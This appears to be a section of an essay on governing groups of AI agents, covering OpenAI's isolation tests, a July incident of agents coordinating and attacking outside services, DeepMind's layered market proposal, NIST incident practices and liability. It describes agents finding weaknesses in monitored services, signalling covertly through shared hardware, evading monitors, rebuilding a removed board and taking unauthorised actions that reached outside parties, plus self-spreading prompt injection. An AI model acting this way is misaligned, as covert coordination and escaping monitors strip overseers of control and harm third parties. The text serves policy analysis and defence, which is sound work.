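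The results show how hard separation is. OpenAI had kept a few connected services for uses such as logging, and its test agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents also found a hidden way to signal each other through shared hardware. OpenAI says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that the agents found no route to the internet they could easily use without its monitors detecting it. It has made such tests part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. These are again the company's own reports, but it would have had little reason to publish the failures if it only wanted to look safe.

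Physically disconnecting the data centres would cost far more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would require research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*).

Agents that share notes need to know who wrote each one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every agent a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. Agents could then ignore notes from agents they don't recognize, and an operator could remove everything a compromised agent had written. But a signature doesn't show whether a note is true, because an agent that has picked up a false belief or a planted instruction will sign its notes like any other agent.

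Notes could also expire. Shorter lifetimes lower the reproduction number of a harmful note, as quick removal by moderators does, but nobody has to recognise the note as harmful first. Useful notes disappear too, unless an agent or person renews them. An operator could require a fresh check before each renewal, which would also catch some honest mistakes. When a note expires on the board, any copies in agents' own files remain.

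Tomašev and colleagues suggest a related measure for shared databases, a fee that rises with an entry's similarity to existing entries. A 95% redundant entry would cost a lot, while a new and verifiable one would cost very little. The fee would make reposting the same text thousands of times expensive. It would also discourage a second agent from confirming the first one's result, though readers need such confirmations to tell a well-tested claim from a guess. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some redundancy is desirable and that the fee would have to suit the problem.

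Finally, operators need a way to stop a whole group. In October 2026, three US agencies led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices that call for shutdown policies covering monitor failures as well as misbehaviour. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should confirm that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

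A group stop has to cover the shared store and any stolen credentials as well as the running agents. The attack on Hugging Face continued after its main coordinators had stopped, and a week later other agents used tools left in Artifactory. A group stop may also have to cover the model. After OpenAI took the first board offline, agents whose model had trained while that board existed built another within days.

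### Would a market with rules be safer?

*Distributional AGI Safety* combines many of these measures into one plan. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills. No single agent would have general ability, so testing agents one at a time could miss that the group has it. They suggest looking instead for tasks that only groups can solve, and for clusters of agents that stay in unusually close contact.

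Their plan has four layers. The first is a market in which agents trade services under fixed rules about identity, reputation and access. The second requires each agent to meet safety standards before it can enter. The third is monitoring by people and machines, and the fourth is outside regulation, including liability and insurance. The market would also have circuit breakers, like the pause that ended the fall of the E-Mini in 2010. If activity between agents jumped suddenly, the breakers might slow some agents down, or pause all nonessential activity until somebody had worked out what was happening.

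The idea builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies such markets by whether they are designed or arise spontaneously, and by how freely they exchange with the outside world. Moltbook had a designer, but much of its activity was unplanned and almost nothing separated it from the rest of the internet. Tomašev and colleagues want deliberately designed markets with a monitored boundary.

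They argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because people can see and regulate what passes between agents but can't easily read what goes on inside a model. The July incident is a serious problem for this argument because the agents communicated through a system that nobody had meant for messages, and a market's rules apply only to exchanges that go through the market. The argument would be much stronger if operators could reliably prevent such side channels, but OpenAI's own tests suggest that this is still difficult.

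Penalties may also work less well on agents than on people. Under the plan, agents would put up a deposit before risky work and lose it if they misbehaved. On the July board, the easiest agents to recruit for risky experiments were those that believed they had already failed. Losing a deposit would have meant little to them, though the deposit might still have made their owner more careful.

The layers also have to fail independently, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Several layers rely on AI judges or overseers, and if these all run on the same model, they could miss the same problems, like the three checkers in the earlier example.

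The paper itself raises the most basic objection, which it calls the *leakage problem*. A market is worth having only if its agents can affect the real world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let harm out. Requiring people to approve important actions helps, but many agents could generate more requests than people can check. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers pay extra for certified safety.

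The same trade-off affects teamwork on a smaller scale. An agent that can post a useful discovery can post a harmful one by the same route, but most of the gains from sharing notes depend on agents building on each other's work quickly. OpenAI maintains that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". Approved channels, such as OpenAI's official messaging tool, are probably the best compromise for a company that runs all its own agents, because the company can keep a full record of those channels and treat any other contact as suspicious. The company loses some speed and whatever agents might have gained from unplanned contact.

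### Who answers for agents with many owners?

On an open network, nobody can apply all these measures. Suppose one person's agent posts a wrong tip on Moltbook, and another person's agent follows it and destroys a customer's records. Neither owner saw the tip, though the second had given their agent access to the records. The site stored the tip, and a model developer supplied the agent that acted on it. Each of them contributed to the loss, but none planned it or could easily have foreseen it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

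They propose tying every agent to a verified owner, including agents created by other agents, and keeping records that let investigators trace a harm back to the decision that caused it. Moltbook had a weak version of the ownership rule, which required owners to claim their agents with a post on X. Better tracing would identify everyone involved, but the law would still have to determine how to divide the blame. Tomašev and colleagues say regulators still need to develop rules for collective responsibility.

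Official guidance has begun to mention groups of agents. The NIST practices define a control incident as one in which "one or more" agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's controls. The July attack would presumably count. But The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary directed, so actions caused by prompt injection don't count. If a thousand agents obeyed an attacker's self-spreading prompt, that would not be a control incident, although the operator would have to take much the same steps to stop it. It is also unclear how the definition applies when agents follow an instruction that another agent issued without anyone directing it to.

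The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, so they offer little help to outsiders whom those agents harm. An executive at Mitiga, a security company that sells protection against such harm, makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. About half of them reached an outside party, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach.

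Other official work is at an earlier stage. In spring 2026, security agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance that lists "structural" and "accountability" risks among the dangers of agents (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). NIST plans separate guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, and participants in its workshop asked for clearer responsibilities across vendors (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). Around the start of December, the head of security at the company Trellix described the US government's efforts as "barely starting" (IT Brew, *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*).

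All of this is guidance, so it doesn't settle who is liable when agents with different owners cause harm together. For now, officials have to use their existing powers. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the July incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Investigating is fairly straightforward when one company ran every agent, but it would be much harder if the agents had 17,000 owners.

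OpenAI's policies now partly cover groups of agents, through the rules on unauthorised coordination and the tests of isolation. But a company can fully apply such rules only to agents it runs itself. When its model powers an assistant on someone else's site, the company may see its own model's side of the exchange but little of what the other agents are doing.

The main duties could reasonably go to whoever runs the shared store. Moltbook's operator, for example, can mark authors, remove notes, limit posting, change the agents' checklist and close the site. But this would be unfair to the people who ran the German wiki, who had never agreed to host agents. In a case like that, the duty should fall on the company whose agents turned the site into a message board.
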